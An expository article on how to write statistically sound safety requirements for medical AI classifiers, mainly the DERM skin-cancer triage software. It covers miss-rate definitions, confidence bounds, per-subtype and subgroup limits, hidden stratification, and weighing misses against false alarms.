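When only a benign label leads to discharge, every wrongful discharge is also a wrong label, so the miss rate by action cannot exceed the miss rate by label. But a hospital can change $a$ without changing the software. If it began sending suspected basal cell carcinomas to a slower clinic, a patient whose melanoma was given that label would wait longer. The specification must therefore include the pathway, and may need to count a slow referral for melanoma as a miss.

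A requirement on label accuracy could make the software less safe. DERM gives a lesion the most serious label whose threshold it crosses, even if a harmless diagnosis is more likely. In Birmingham, the first version labelled 1,985 lesions as melanoma, and 133 of them were. The other 1,852 labels were wrong, but they erred on the side of caution.

### Four readings of "at least 95%"

Suppose a classifier detects $x$ of the $n$ melanomas in a test. Let $\theta$ be its true sensitivity, the fraction it would detect over an unlimited number of similar cases. A requirement of "at least 95% sensitivity" could mean any of the following.

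| Reading | Formula |
|---|---|
| The sample estimate is at least 95% | $x/n \ge 0.95$ |
| The lower confidence bound is at least 95% | $L(x,n) \ge 0.95$, where $P(L \le \theta) \ge 1-\delta$ |
| The average over repeated calibrations is at least 95% | $E_D[\theta(t_D)] \ge 0.95$ |
| Every site and subgroup reaches 95% | $\theta_g \ge 0.95$ for every group $g$ |

The confidence bound $L$ is computed from the test data so that it lies at or below the true sensitivity with a stated probability $1-\delta$, often 95%. It is no higher than the estimate, so a classifier that passes on the bound also passes on the estimate. However, classifiers often pass on the estimate but fail on the bound. In Birmingham, DERM's first version labelled 133 of 140 melanomas correctly, which is exactly 95%, but the published interval runs from 90% to 97.6%. The second version labelled all 58 correctly, but its interval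 starts at 93.8%, still below 95%.

Whether a classifier passes can depend on whether the confidence bound is one-sided or two-sided. The published intervals are two-sided, with a 2.5% chance of error at each end. A one-sided bound from the same formula, with the whole 5% at the lower end, would be 95.5% for the 58 melanomas and would pass. The phrase "with 95% confidence" is therefore not exact enough unless the specification also states which type of bound it means.

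Regulators do not always choose between these readings. FDA's *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices* (2026) covers software that helps dermatologists assess suspicious skin lesions. For lesions with high metastatic potential (those likely to spread), testing must demonstrate "at least 90% sensitivity", or the manufacturer must justify a lower figure. One commenter recommended a lower confidence bound above 90%. The final rule requires confidence intervals in the labelling but does not specify whether the 90% applies to the estimate or the bound. A device that detected 90 of 100 melanomas would pass on the estimate, although its true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 83%.

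Pai's aviation requirement resolves sampling uncertainty in the device's favor. The true miss probability per image must be at most 0.1, but the observed share of misses among a sign's 12 images may reach 0.187, the expected share plus one standard deviation, which allows two misses. If misses are independent, a detector with a true miss rate of 0.2 would stay within this allowance for more than half of the signs. With a confidence bound, the uncertainty from a small test counts against the manufacturer instead.

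The average over calibrations matters when developers set the decision threshold from a sample $D$ of labelled cases. Another sample would give another threshold $t_D$ and another sensitivity. If half of the possible samples led to 98% and half to 92%, the average would be 95%, but a hospital would have an even chance of receiving the 92% version. A stricter alternative requires the sensitivity to reach 95% in most calibrations:

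$$P_D(\theta(t_D) \ge 0.95) \ge 1-\delta$$

Sesia and Svetnik compare the same two kinds of guarantee for selecting low-risk patients. They find that controlling the average typically lets them select more patients than the more conservative high-probability guarantee. Neither guarantee implies the other. If 95% of calibrations gave a sensitivity of exactly 95% and the rest gave zero, the high-probability requirement would hold with $\delta = 0.05$, but the average sensitivity would be only about 90%.

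Requiring a minimum sensitivity in every group is stronger than requiring it only for the whole population, because overall sensitivity is a weighted average of the groups' sensitivities. Suppose 950 melanomas occur in people with light skin and 50 in people with dark skin. A classifier that detects 96% of the melanomas in people with light skin and 76% of those in people with dark skin has an overall sensitivity of 95%. The most demanding version requires the lower confidence bound on sensitivity to reach 95% in every group.

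### Limits on other quantities

A team could limit something other than the miss rate $m$, but a bad classifier can satisfy each of the usual alternatives too.

| Quantity | Example of a limit | A bad classifier that satisfies it |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | $P(\text{negative} \mid k) \le 5\%$ | Flags everyone |
| NPV | $P(\text{not } k \mid \text{negative}) \ge 99\%$ | Clears everyone, where prevalence is below 1% |
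| Misses per 1,000 patients | $1000 \times P(k \text{ and negative}) \le 2$ | Misses 40% of melanomas, where 5 patients in 1,000 have one |
| Misses relative to clinicians | $m_{\text{AI}} \le m_{\text{clinician}} + \Delta$ | Misses 30% of melanomas, where clinicians also miss 30% |

NPV has the advantage of describing the risk to someone the classifier has cleared. Sesia and Svetnik use such a limit for a hypothetical trial of less intensive cancer treatment, in which at most 10% of enrolled patients should have an adverse event within three months. If only 8% of all candidates would have one, enrolling everyone meets the limit.

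The number of misses per 1,000 patients relates most directly to a limit on total harm. Because it rises with prevalence, the same classifier can pass in one clinic and fail in another. A hospital can use this figure to plan, but a manufacturer that sells to many hospitals also needs a limit on the miss rate.

Comparing a classifier with clinicians seems natural because they are the alternative, but it requires a margin $\Delta$ and a study large enough to test it. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), guidance from the body that advises the NHS on new technologies, reviewed two such studies of DERM. In one, DERM's sensitivity for cancer was 94.0%, and that of dermatologists working from images was 97.0%. Neither study tested for equivalence. NICE's committee noted that the confidence intervals overlapped and found no evidence that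 DERM was less sensitive. Overlapping intervals are weak support for a safety claim, since small studies produce wide intervals that overlap easily. In the other study, DERM was slightly more sensitive than dermatologists who saw patients in person (96.0% against 93.8%) but much less specific (45.0% against 77.4%).

Comparisons of overall accuracy can also hide extra misses, so a separate limit on misses is necessary. FDA's 2026 rule requires doctors who use the software to be more accurate than doctors who do not, but does not specify how to measure accuracy. Suppose 50 of 1,000 lesions are melanomas. Unaided doctors find 45 and wrongly flag 400 other lesions, while doctors with the software find 43 and wrongly flag 300. The share of correct decisions rises from 59.5% to 69.3%, although two more melanomas go undetected.

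### The classifier that flags everyone

A program that refers every patient without examining any image has a miss rate of zero. It satisfies every limit on the miss rate, in every subgroup and at any confidence level, but it does not reduce the number of appointments.

MelaFind came close to this. In its main trial it detected 98.3% of melanomas and showed a sensitivity of at least 95% with 95% confidence. Its specificity was 10.6%, so it flagged about nine in ten of the lesions that were not melanoma. The FDA approved it partly because the dermatologists in the study had an even lower specificity of 5.5%. Another approved device, Nevisense, detected 96.6% of melanomas with a specificity of 34.4%. A miss limit of 5% would not distinguish between the two devices, although Nevisense cleared a much larger share of the harmless lesions in its study.

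One commenter on FDA's rule proposed requiring that sensitivity and specificity add up to more than one. The requirement would exclude programs that ignore the image, because flagging a random share $q$ of patients gives a sensitivity of $q$ and a specificity of $1-q$. It would exclude little else, and MelaFind, with a sum of 1.089, would pass. FDA instead requires manufacturers to justify their specificity clinically but sets no minimum.

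A second constraint can be a minimum specificity, which requires defining "negative" as carefully as a miss. DERM's second version reportedly had a specificity of 73.4% for benign lesions in Birmingham, but that figure excluded atypical naevi (unusual-looking moles). Anderson and colleagues point out that the software classified only 78 of the 193 atypical naevi as non-malignant. Thomas and colleagues reply that the hospitals had agreed to keep such lesions on the urgent pathway. That choice is defensible, but dermatologists still have to spend time on every atypical mole.

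A limit on workload includes that time. It should cover everyone who arrives, not just the patients whom the software assesses. In Birmingham, DERM's second version marked 41.2% of assessed cases as eligible for discharge, but only 31.0% of all referred cases. Without a limit on deferrals, a program could label every image "unreadable" and miss nobody. If the team calculated specificity only from readable images, it would also record no false alarms.

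### A complete specification

The following specification, with illustrative numbers, is for an invented classifier that discharges some patients from an urgent skin cancer pathway without a clinician's review. In it, $X$ is a patient, $H$ the hospital, $A$ the action, and $Y$ the set of skin cancers that the reference standard finds in the patient's photographed lesions.

| Part | In words | In symbols |
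|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Adults referred with one to three suspicious lesions, photographed with a listed camera. Staff exclude ulcerated lesions, lesions over 15 mm and those on nails, palms, soles or mucous membranes before the software runs | $X \in U$ |
| Action | The software discharges a patient only if it labels every lesion benign. It refers the patient if any lesion looks suspicious, and otherwise defers if any image is unreadable | $A \in \{\text{discharge, refer, defer}\}$ |
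| Reference standard | Two pathologists' reading of a biopsy or, without a biopsy, a search for any skin cancer diagnosis at the same spot within 12 months | $Y$ |
| Miss limits | Each hospital discharges at most 3% of patients with melanoma, 5% with squamous cell carcinoma and 10% with basal cell carcinoma | $P(A = \text{discharge} \mid k \in Y, X \in U, H = h) \le \alpha_k$ for every $k$ and $h$ |
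| Usefulness | The software discharges at least 40% of patients without skin cancer | $P(A = \text{discharge} \mid Y = \varnothing, X \in U) \ge 0.40$ |
| Deferrals | The software defers at most 10% of patients | $P(A = \text{defer} \mid X \in U) \le 0.10$ |
| Evidence | For each miss limit, the exact one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the miss rate is within the limit | $\overline{m}_{k,h} \le \alpha_k$ for every $k$ and $h$ |

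The miss limits apply to the classifier's true miss rates, and the last row defines when a test is sufficient evidence that the classifier meets them. A hospital that tests the software on 300 patients with melanoma can accept three wrongful discharges but not four, even though four is only 1.3%. Because every bound must pass, software with even one true miss rate above its limit has at most a 5% chance of passing all the tests.

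The specification also depends on assumptions about people. A dermatologist must promptly examine every lesion of each referred or deferred patient, because the software may have flagged a harmless mole and overlooked the melanoma beside it. The team must also trace nearly all discharged patients for 12 months. Patients with black or brown skin are excluded from the intended use for now and see a clinician. NICE recommends a professional review for this group when hospitals use DERM, because the evidence is limited, and it left its recommendations unchanged in March 2026.

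A program that flags everyone, clears everyone or defers everyone fails this specification. A classifier could still pass while discharging every patient with Merkel cell carcinoma, a rare and aggressive skin cancer, because none of the three miss limits covers these patients and they do not count as cancer-free either.

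## Which findings need a limit of their own

A single limit on missed skin cancers does not protect all patients equally. Suppose that of 100 patients with skin cancer, 90 have basal cell carcinoma, which grows slowly and rarely spreads, and 10 have melanoma. A classifier that finds every basal cell carcinoma but misses two melanomas has a pooled sensitivity of 98%, but its sensitivity for melanoma is 80%.

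The pooled figure hides this because it is an average weighted by how common each cancer is:

$$S = \sum_k w_k S_k$$

Here $S_k$ is the sensitivity for category $k$, and $w_k$ is that category's share of cancers. If the classifier is perfect on every other category, its sensitivity for category $k$ can be as low as $1-(1-S)/w_k$ while the pooled sensitivity remains $S$. Under a pooled minimum of 95%, it could miss half of the melanomas in this example, or every case of a cancer that makes up 5% or less of the total.

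In *Improving Medical AI Safety by Addressing Hidden Stratification*, Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon imagine a trial in which doctors and software each find 95% of cancers, and 5% of the cancers belong to a rare, aggressive subtype. Doctors are trained to look hard for that subtype, so most of the cancers they miss are slow-growing. The software learned "cancer" as one group from data with few aggressive examples, so most of its misses are aggressive cancers. The two have the same sensitivity, but patients would die if the software replaced the doctors.

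Whether a classifier meets a pooled limit also depends on the mix of patients. In the DERM study by Thomas and colleagues, melanomas made up 19% of the cancers in one Birmingham sample and 32% in the next. A classifier that detected 85% of melanomas and 99% of other cancers would detect 96.4% of all cancers in the first sample and 94.5% in the second, so the same software would pass a 95% limit and then fail it.

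DERM's results show a milder version of the problem. Its manufacturer, Skin Analytics, reports in comments published in NICE's *Diagnostics Consultation Document* that DERM detected 3,608 of 3,708 skin cancers and 631 of 664 melanomas. It therefore missed 2.7% of all skin cancers but 5.0% of melanomas, the most dangerous of the common types.

### Grounds for a separate category

The most obvious reason to give a finding its own limit is that it is often fatal. Thomas and colleagues note that melanoma accounts for about 1% of skin cancers but 90% of skin cancer deaths. A finding may also need its own limit because it is urgent, as a collapsed lung is, or because it is treatable, since a miss does the most harm when prompt treatment would have worked.

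Even a mild disease can justify its own category because of what the clinician does next. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of skin conditions that may or may not be infectious. Steroid creams treat the non-infectious ones but often make infections worse, so a classifier that mistakes an infection for eczema can lead a doctor to prescribe a harmful treatment.

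These considerations affect the likely harm from a miss. Suppose, for illustration, that delay seriously harms half of the patients with a missed melanoma and 2% of those with a missed basal cell carcinoma. In the group of 100 patients, the expected number of serious harms would be 1 if the two missed cancers were melanomas and 0.04 if they were basal cell carcinomas. Pooled sensitivity would be 98% in both cases. Two findings can reasonably share a limit when missing either would do about the same harm, but missing a melanoma is likely to do much more harm than missing a basal cell carcinoma.

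DERM's targets broadly follow this logic. They are 95% for melanoma and squamous cell carcinoma, which can both spread, and 90% for basal cell carcinoma, Bowen's disease and actinic keratosis. The last two can develop into squamous cell carcinoma. However, Skin Analytics bases the targets on the best clinical performance in published studies, then agrees them with its clinical advisers. The targets therefore reflect what clinicians have achieved rather than a calculation of tolerable harm.

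### Overlapping, graded and disputed diagnoses

A lesion can look like more than one disease. DERM then reports the most serious diagnosis whose threshold the lesion crosses.

This rule makes separate limits easier to meet. No diagnosis outranks melanoma, so DERM's sensitivity for melanoma depends only on the melanoma threshold. If the company lowers that threshold, DERM will mislabel some basal cell carcinomas as melanoma but still refer them, and wrongful discharges will not increase in any category.

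The drawback is false alarms. One clinician told NICE that DERM was labelling ulcerated basal cell carcinomas as melanoma. Ulcerated lesions are outside DERM's intended use, but the assistants who take the photographs may not recognise them. The clinician also found it hard to tell patients that they needed no treatment after the software had rated them high risk, and suspected that biopsies had increased as a result.

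Patients can also have two cancers at once. Someone with a melanoma and a basal cell carcinoma should count towards both limits. Otherwise a team could assign the patient to the category with the looser limit.

Graded diagnoses are harder because there are no natural boundaries between the categories. Moles range from ordinary to atypical, and melanomas range from in situ (confined to the top layer of skin) to invasive. Skin Analytics reports a sensitivity of 98% for 1,041 invasive melanomas and 97% for all 1,889 melanomas that DERM assessed between December 2023 and November 2025. If both figures count misses in the same way, the sensitivity for the other 848, presumably in situ, was about 95%. It makes sense to report invasive melanoma separately because it can spread.

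Pathologists do not agree on where these boundaries lie. In their reply to critics, Thomas and colleagues cite a large study that found diagnoses ranging from moderately atypical moles to early invasive melanoma were neither accurate nor reproducible. Suppose one pathologist finds 100 melanomas in a test set, and another agrees on those but also counts 10 borderline lesions as melanoma. If the classifier misses three of the 100 and six of the 10, its sensitivity is 97% by the first pathologist's count, which meets a 95% target, but 91.8% by the second's, which does not.

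A specification that relies on two pathologists needs a rule for disagreements. It could count a lesion as melanoma if either pathologist does, which is cautious but includes lesions that may be harmless. Counting only the lesions on which they agree leaves out the most difficult cases and makes the classifier look more accurate than it is. A third pathologist can break ties, but the result still depends on who that is. Calculating the miss rate under each of the first two rules would at least show whether the choice between them matters.

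Some cancers, including many low-grade prostate cancers, grow too slowly to ever harm the patient, and finding them can lead to surgery or radiotherapy with no benefit. A strict limit on missing these cancers would encourage overtreatment, as would a pooled limit that includes them. One option is to limit misses only above a stated grade and report the rest without a limit. But a biopsy can miss the most aggressive part of a tumour, so some patients graded below the cut-off will turn out to need treatment.

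### Subtypes nobody labelled

Even a well-chosen category can contain an unidentified group of patients for whom the classifier performs poorly. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues call this hidden stratification and look for it in three sets of X-rays.

The most worrying example is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. The team tested a model trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist who reviewed its false negatives noticed that many of these patients had no chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition. The team then labelled the test set for drains and found that 80% of the pneumothorax cases had one. The area under the ROC curve was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The model had apparently learned to recognise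 the drain as a sign of the disease. It therefore did worse on untreated patients, whose lives were at risk, than on those already being treated.

Poor performance on a subtype justifies a separate limit only if the misses do harm. In the second dataset, a hip fracture detector had an overall sensitivity of 98.1% on 643 fractures, but 90.0% on the 38 subtle fractures and 91.1% on the 81 cervical fractures (breaks in the neck of the thigh bone). In the third dataset, of limb X-rays labelled normal or abnormal, the area under the curve was 0.98 for images with metal implants but 0.76 for degenerative joint disease, which the original labels had often overlooked. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues doubt that this last gap matters clinically, since degenerative disease is rarely urgent.

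These experiments show that hidden stratification can be severe, but not how common it is, because the team chose datasets with features it expected to cause trouble, such as rare subtypes and unreliable labels. For chest and limb X-rays, the team reported only areas under the curve, not miss rates at the threshold a hospital would use.

The team tried three ways to find such subtypes. Experts can list subtypes in advance and label the test set for them, but they will overlook any they do not think of. They can also review the classifier's errors, which is how the radiologist noticed the drains, but a rare subtype may produce too few errors to form a visible pattern. Or a program can group the images by the features the network computes from them, and people can inspect the groups with the most errors. This worked well for pneumothorax, where 17% of the cases in the high-error group had drains,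 compared with 84% in the low-error group. It did not clearly separate either subtype on the limb X-rays.

*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests that grouping can fail because training encourages a network to ignore incidental differences between images, so its internal features may not reflect the differences in image quality that cause errors. Sorting cases by age, sex or scanner does not help either if nobody recorded the relevant difference. Some training methods can improve a model's performance on its worst group, but *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that they generally assume someone has already identified the groups.

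Reviewing errors remains useful despite its limits. Liu and colleagues describe an audit of a hip fracture detector that was wrong on 2.5% of all cases. The auditor noticed that many of the errors were in patients with abnormal bones or joints, labelled every such case in the dataset, and found that the detector was wrong on 50% of them. Liu and colleagues warn that findings like this come from small samples and many comparisons, so auditors should treat them as tentative until more cases confirm them.

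Nobody can test every subtype. Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon mention that even a dermatology dataset with more than 2,000 diagnostic categories left out some visual differences that matter, such as ink marks on the skin. They propose testing the subtypes that are both dangerous and likely to cause errors because they are rare, hard to see or unreliably labeled. For a skin classifier, melanoma without pigment is a good candidate. It is uncommon and can look harmless, so a classifier could miss most cases and still meet a limit on melanoma as a whole.

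### DERM's results by category

The study by Thomas and colleagues ran from July 2021 to October 2022, and version B of DERM replaced version A in April 2022. Skin Analytics funded the study, and several of its employees helped write the paper. In the table, a melanoma counts as detected only if DERM labelled it melanoma, but the pooled figure counts any cancer as detected if DERM labelled it as any of the three main types.

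| Hospital and version | Melanomas detected | Sensitivity (95% interval) | All skin cancers detected | Sensitivity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birmingham, A | 133 of 140 | 95.0% (90–97.6%) | 722 of 752 | 96.0% (94.4–97.2%) |
| West Suffolk, A | 32 of 33 | 97.0% (84.7–99.5%) | 149 of 150 | 99.3% (96.3–99.9%) |
| Birmingham, B | 58 of 58 | 100% (93.8–100%) | 178 of 180 | 98.9% (96–99.7%) |
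| West Suffolk, B | 18 of 18 | 100% (82.4–100%) | 68 of 68 | 100% (94.7–100%) |

The first row supports only one of the four readings of "at least 95%", the one about the sample estimate. One more miss would have lowered that estimate to 94.3%. Even the one-sided confidence bound is only about 91%, and the result does not cover repeated calibrations or each patient group. Thomas and colleagues say in their reply to critics that DERM "exceeded" its targets, but in this sample it exactly equalled its melanoma target.

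None of the four melanoma intervals lies entirely above 95%, but two of the four pooled intervals do. A team that tested only pooled sensitivity could therefore claim strong evidence from a study that did not show the melanoma target was met.

A dermatologist employed by the company also reviewed every case that DERM marked for discharge. In Birmingham, version A marked 1,393 cases, and this review led to the discovery of 11 skin cancers among them. Without the review, those patients would have left the urgent pathway. That would be grounds to withdraw the software if all 11 cancers were melanomas, but might not be if they were all basal cell carcinomas.

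The second reader found no cancers among the cases that version B marked for discharge. That is encouraging, but some patients were still waiting for biopsy results when the study ended. Anderson and colleagues point out that the share of patients with a recorded cancer fell by about half in Birmingham after the switch to version B. Thomas and colleagues accept that more missed cancers might emerge with complete follow-up.

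Later data are much stronger. McLauchlan, Jacklin and colleagues, in *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, cover 31 care pathways from December 2023 to November 2025. All of them work for Skin Analytics. They report the following sensitivities:

| Category | Cases | Target | Sensitivity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 1,889 | 95% | 96.9% (96.1–97.6%) |
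| Squamous cell carcinoma | 2,334 | 95% | 98.1% (97.5–98.6%) |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 5,420 | 90% | 97.9% (97.5–98.2%) |

Every interval lies above its target, so DERM now meets all three on the stricter reading too. The main weakness is that 22.5% of the lesions it assessed had no confirmed outcome. The figures also combine all 31 pathways, so they do not show that DERM meets the targets in each one.

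### Rare cancers and dark skin

DERM has no label for rare skin cancers and no target for them. Thomas and colleagues found 19 such cancers, including sarcomas and a lymphoma. DERM labelled 16 of them as melanoma or squamous cell carcinoma, which was the wrong name but led to the right action. It labelled the other three benign. Two were the melanomas beneath the skin that a photograph could not have shown, but the third was the lymphoma, which had visibly changed the skin. DERM's sensitivity for these rare cancers was therefore 84% (16 of 19), with a 95% interval from about 62% to 94%.

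The company's latest figures give little information about this group. The pooled result covers 9,742 skin cancers, 99 more than the three main types combined. If each row counts misses in the same way, the published pooled sensitivity would be 98% whether DERM had missed none of those 99 or about a quarter of them.

A specification can cover these patients without requiring the software to name their diseases, by limiting how often the software discharges a patient with any other skin cancer. That limit would itself be pooled, since the group ranges from slow-growing tumours to Merkel cell carcinoma, but it is better than leaving these patients out.

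Patient groups, like diseases, may need limits of their own, but the study at the two hospitals had very little evidence on dark skin. Only 94 of the 8,571 lesions with a confirmed diagnosis were on skin recorded as Fitzpatrick type V or VI, the two darkest of six types. One of the 94 was a basal cell carcinoma, which DERM referred, and none was a melanoma. A single success is consistent with almost any sensitivity, since the one-sided 95% lower bound is 5%. Other patients may also have had dark skin, because staff had not recorded skin type for 63% of the lesions in the first Birmingham sample.

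Skin Analytics says that since 2020 DERM has correctly identified every melanoma, squamous cell carcinoma and basal cell carcinoma it has assessed in patients with these skin types. The claim is hard to evaluate because the company doesn't state how many cancers there were, and ten out of ten would be much weaker evidence than 200 out of 200.

Data are scarce partly because skin cancer is uncommon in these groups. Stakeholders told NICE that people from Black and Asian ethnic groups account for less than 0.5% of UK skin cancer diagnoses. Public image collections don't make up for this shortage. *Colorimeter-Supervised Skin Tone Estimation from Dermatoscopic Images for Fairness Auditing* (2026) used a neural network to estimate skin tone in two of them and classified fewer than 1% of subjects as type V or VI.

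DERM's exclusions add to the problem because DERM does not assess the palms, the soles or under the nails, where people with darker skin are most likely to develop melanoma. Patients with lesions at these sites go directly to a dermatologist, which is safer than an unreliable label. But the exclusion also means that good results for DERM on dark skin would not cover the melanomas these patients are most likely to have.

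NICE's 2025 assessment allowed the NHS to use DERM for three years while the company gathers more evidence, provided that a healthcare professional reviews the lesions of people with black or brown skin. NHS England supports this second review for the full three years, although it says DERM has so far performed similarly in these groups and overall. NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025) classes accuracy on skin types V and VI as essential evidence, without which the committee cannot recommend routine use.

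NICE kept a human check in place for patients with dark skin until there is enough evidence to judge whether DERM performs equally well for them. This is a reasonable way to handle a group that is too small for a statistical guarantee, because it avoids both assuming equal performance and excluding these patients from the service. The drawback is that they may wait longer for a result than others.

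### How far to subdivide

Setting a separate limit for every disease, hospital and skin type leaves fewer cases in each category, which makes it harder to show that the classifier meets each limit. At West Suffolk, version B of DERM detected all 68 cancers, including all 18 melanomas. The lower end of the confidence interval for sensitivity is 94.7% for the cancers and 82.4% for the melanomas, a difference due entirely to the number of cases.

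Even the large dataset from 31 pathways, with 1,889 melanomas, has an average of only 61 per pathway. By the exact method, showing with 95% confidence that sensitivity is at least 95% takes 59 melanomas with no misses. A classifier with a true sensitivity of 97% would detect all 61 melanomas only about 16% of the time, so it would probably fail in most pathways despite being good enough in all of them. Separate limits for two skin-tone groups and three cancers in each pathway would bring the total to 186 limits, and each extra limit is another chance for a safe classifier to fail through bad luck.

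Teams can reduce the problem by merging categories whose misses do similar harm. They can also collect more cases of the rare disease, which Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon recommend over gathering thousands more random cases. This works because a miss rate is calculated only from patients who have the disease. A hospital that sees two cases a year could use images from specialist centres, provided that those patients resemble its own. Specialist centres may see more advanced tumours, which are easier to detect.

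Some categories will remain too small for any useful limit. A hospital can send those patients to a clinician if staff can identify them before the software runs, as they can with dark skin or a lesion on the sole. They can't do this for Merkel cell carcinoma, because nobody knows that a patient has it until the biopsy, but the hospital can investigate each miss. Thomas and colleagues describe a panel of three dermatologists and an AI specialist who review each false negative and decide whether it was due to the software, an unusual lesion or a patient whom DERM should not have assessed. This review can't establish a miss rate, but it could reveal that the software has a problem with Merkel cell carcinoma long before a hospital had seen 59 cases.

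## How low the limit should be, and what it costs

DERM's targets come from the best clinical performance in published studies. A health service could instead base its targets on the harm it will tolerate, or on the number of needless referrals it would accept to find one more cancer. These approaches can lead to very different limits for the same classifier.

### No worse than clinicians

Patients already run the risk that a clinician will miss something, so software that misses no more than clinicians do should leave them no worse off. The NHS England white paper *Evaluating Pathways for AI Dermatology in Skin Cancer Detection* (2024) uses this reasoning to propose a standard for software that discharges people with suspected skin cancer. It pools 19 studies in which dermatologists examined patients in person, and reports an NPV of 98.0% for melanoma. But melanoma made up 8.1% of the lesions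 in those studies, compared with 2.5% of those DERM assessed. In the two studies with a prevalence close to DERM's, the NPV was 98.9%. The paper therefore suggests a target of 99%, which DERM exceeded with 99.8%.

A 99% NPV target is much looser than it sounds. DERM assessed 33,693 lesions, including 835 melanomas, and correctly labelled 26,885 of the others as not melanoma. With that many true negatives, it could have mislabelled 271 melanomas, nearly a third of them, and still had an NPV of 99%. It mislabelled 59, and 19 of those went to a dermatologist because DERM classified them as other suspicious lesions. The human benchmark is also uncertain, since the two studies behind it covered only 1,714 lesions. NHS England advises treating such standards as a starting point rather than fixed benchmarks.

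The main objection to parity with clinicians is that a classifier can do more harm than they do with the same number of misses. *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024) compared a commercial tool with radiologists' reports on the chest X-rays of 1,961 Danish patients. The researchers set the software's threshold to match the reports' sensitivity of 87.2%. At that threshold, the software and the radiologists each missed 158 X-rays with notable findings. A radiologist who did not know the source of each miss graded 27 of the software's misses as critical, compared with 14 of the radiologists'.

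In the Radiological Society of North America's 2024 press release *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays*, the study's lead author, Louis Plesner, concludes that software has to be more sensitive than a radiologist to maintain the standard of care. He suggests this is because radiologists interpret an image in light of the patient's clinical situation, and the software does not. In this study, the software needed a sensitivity of 95.4% to bring its critical misses down to the radiologists' level.

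The benchmark also depends on what counts as a miss. In an earlier study of X-rays taken at four Danish hospitals in the same month, January 2020, *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, Plesner, Müller and colleagues found that radiologists' reports had a sensitivity of only 72.3%. The figure was low largely because the researchers counted minor abnormalities that the later study treated as unremarkable. A manufacturer free to choose its comparison could pick the one that was easier to meet. In *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) propose basing the benchmark instead on the UK's written competency standards for people who report chest X-rays.

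### An absolute limit on harm

The miss budget is based on the number of harmed patients that a service will accept. Its premise is that some levels of harm are intolerable whoever causes them, so matching clinicians' current performance is not enough to justify a limit. In the earlier Danish study, the radiologists' reports missed 6.5% of X-rays with critical findings. A hospital might reasonably reject that rate for a machine that it can set to be more cautious.

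But an absolute limit doesn't account for what happens to patients if the hospital rejects the software. If radiologists miss 10% of cancers, a classifier misses 6%, and the limit is 5%, enforcing the limit would leave patients with the radiologists, who miss more. Rejecting the software may also mean a long wait. Nash and colleagues cite an estimate that 330,000 X-rays in the UK had waited more than 30 days for a report. A tumour can grow during that wait, just as it can after a missed diagnosis.

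### Weighing misses against false alarms

The third approach is to choose whatever does the most good on average. Suppose a patient has a probability $p$ of having cancer. Let $B$ be the benefit of referring someone who has cancer instead of clearing them, and $H$ the harm of referring someone who does not. Referral does more good than harm on average when

$$pB > (1-p)H, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{H}{B}$$

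The threshold for referral, $p_t$, is the probability at which the two sides are equal. If a doctor refers only patients whose risk is above 2%, then $H/B$ is 0.02 divided by 0.98, or 1/49. Among 50 patients with a 2% risk, one has cancer and 49 do not, so the doctor gives one missed cancer the same weight as 49 needless referrals. A threshold of 1% would make it 99 needless referrals, and a threshold of 10% would make it nine.

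The formula works only if $p$ is a calibrated probability, meaning that about 2% of the patients to whom the classifier assigns a 2% risk have cancer. Many classifiers rank patients well but produce uncalibrated scores, so a score of 0.02 may correspond to a risk of 0.5% or 10%.

The exchange rate also depends on what a false alarm leads to. Forty-nine false alarms do considerable harm if each one sends a healthy person for a biopsy, but they take perhaps an hour or two of work if each only means that a radiologist reads an X-ray as usual. The harm of each false alarm also depends on how busy the clinic is. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, point out that even a technically correct recommendation can do harm if the threshold produces more referrals than the system can handle. In a full clinic, one more needless referral may delay the appointment of someone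 who has cancer.

The main objection is ethical, because the calculation lets many small harms to some people outweigh one large harm to someone else. Enough avoided recalls could justify a missed cancer, and a classifier that fails a small group of patients could still score well if it served everyone else efficiently. People who find that unacceptable will want a fixed limit on misses, at least for the most dangerous findings.

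### Where net benefit and a miss limit disagree

Decision curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006, uses the same exchange rate to score a classifier on a group of $n$ patients:

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{n} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{n} \times \frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

Net benefit is the number of cancers found per patient, minus a deduction for false alarms. Clearing everyone gives a net benefit of zero, so a classifier with a negative value does more harm than clearing everyone.

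The table shows a hypothetical classifier at three settings, applied to 10,000 patients, 100 of whom have cancer. The last two rows give the net benefit per 10,000 patients.

| | Strict | Middle | Loose | Refer everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 98 | 95 | 92 | 100 |
| False alarms | 5,940 | 3,465 | 1,980 | 9,900 |
| One cancer worth 49 false alarms | −23 | 24 | 52 | −102 |
| One cancer worth 1,000 false alarms | 92.1 | 91.5 | 90.0 | 90.1 |

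A 5% limit on misses allows the strict and middle settings but not the loose one. At an exchange rate of 49, the loose setting is best, and the strict one is worse than clearing everyone without looking at an image. At an exchange rate of 1,000, the strict setting is best.

The conflict arises because every miss limit implies how many false alarms are worth accepting to find one more cancer. Moving from the loose setting to the strict one finds six more cancers and causes 3,960 more false alarms, or 660 for each cancer. A team that prefers the strict setting must believe that finding one more cancer justifies at least 660 needless referrals. If it is unwilling to defend that figure, it should loosen the limit or look for a better classifier.

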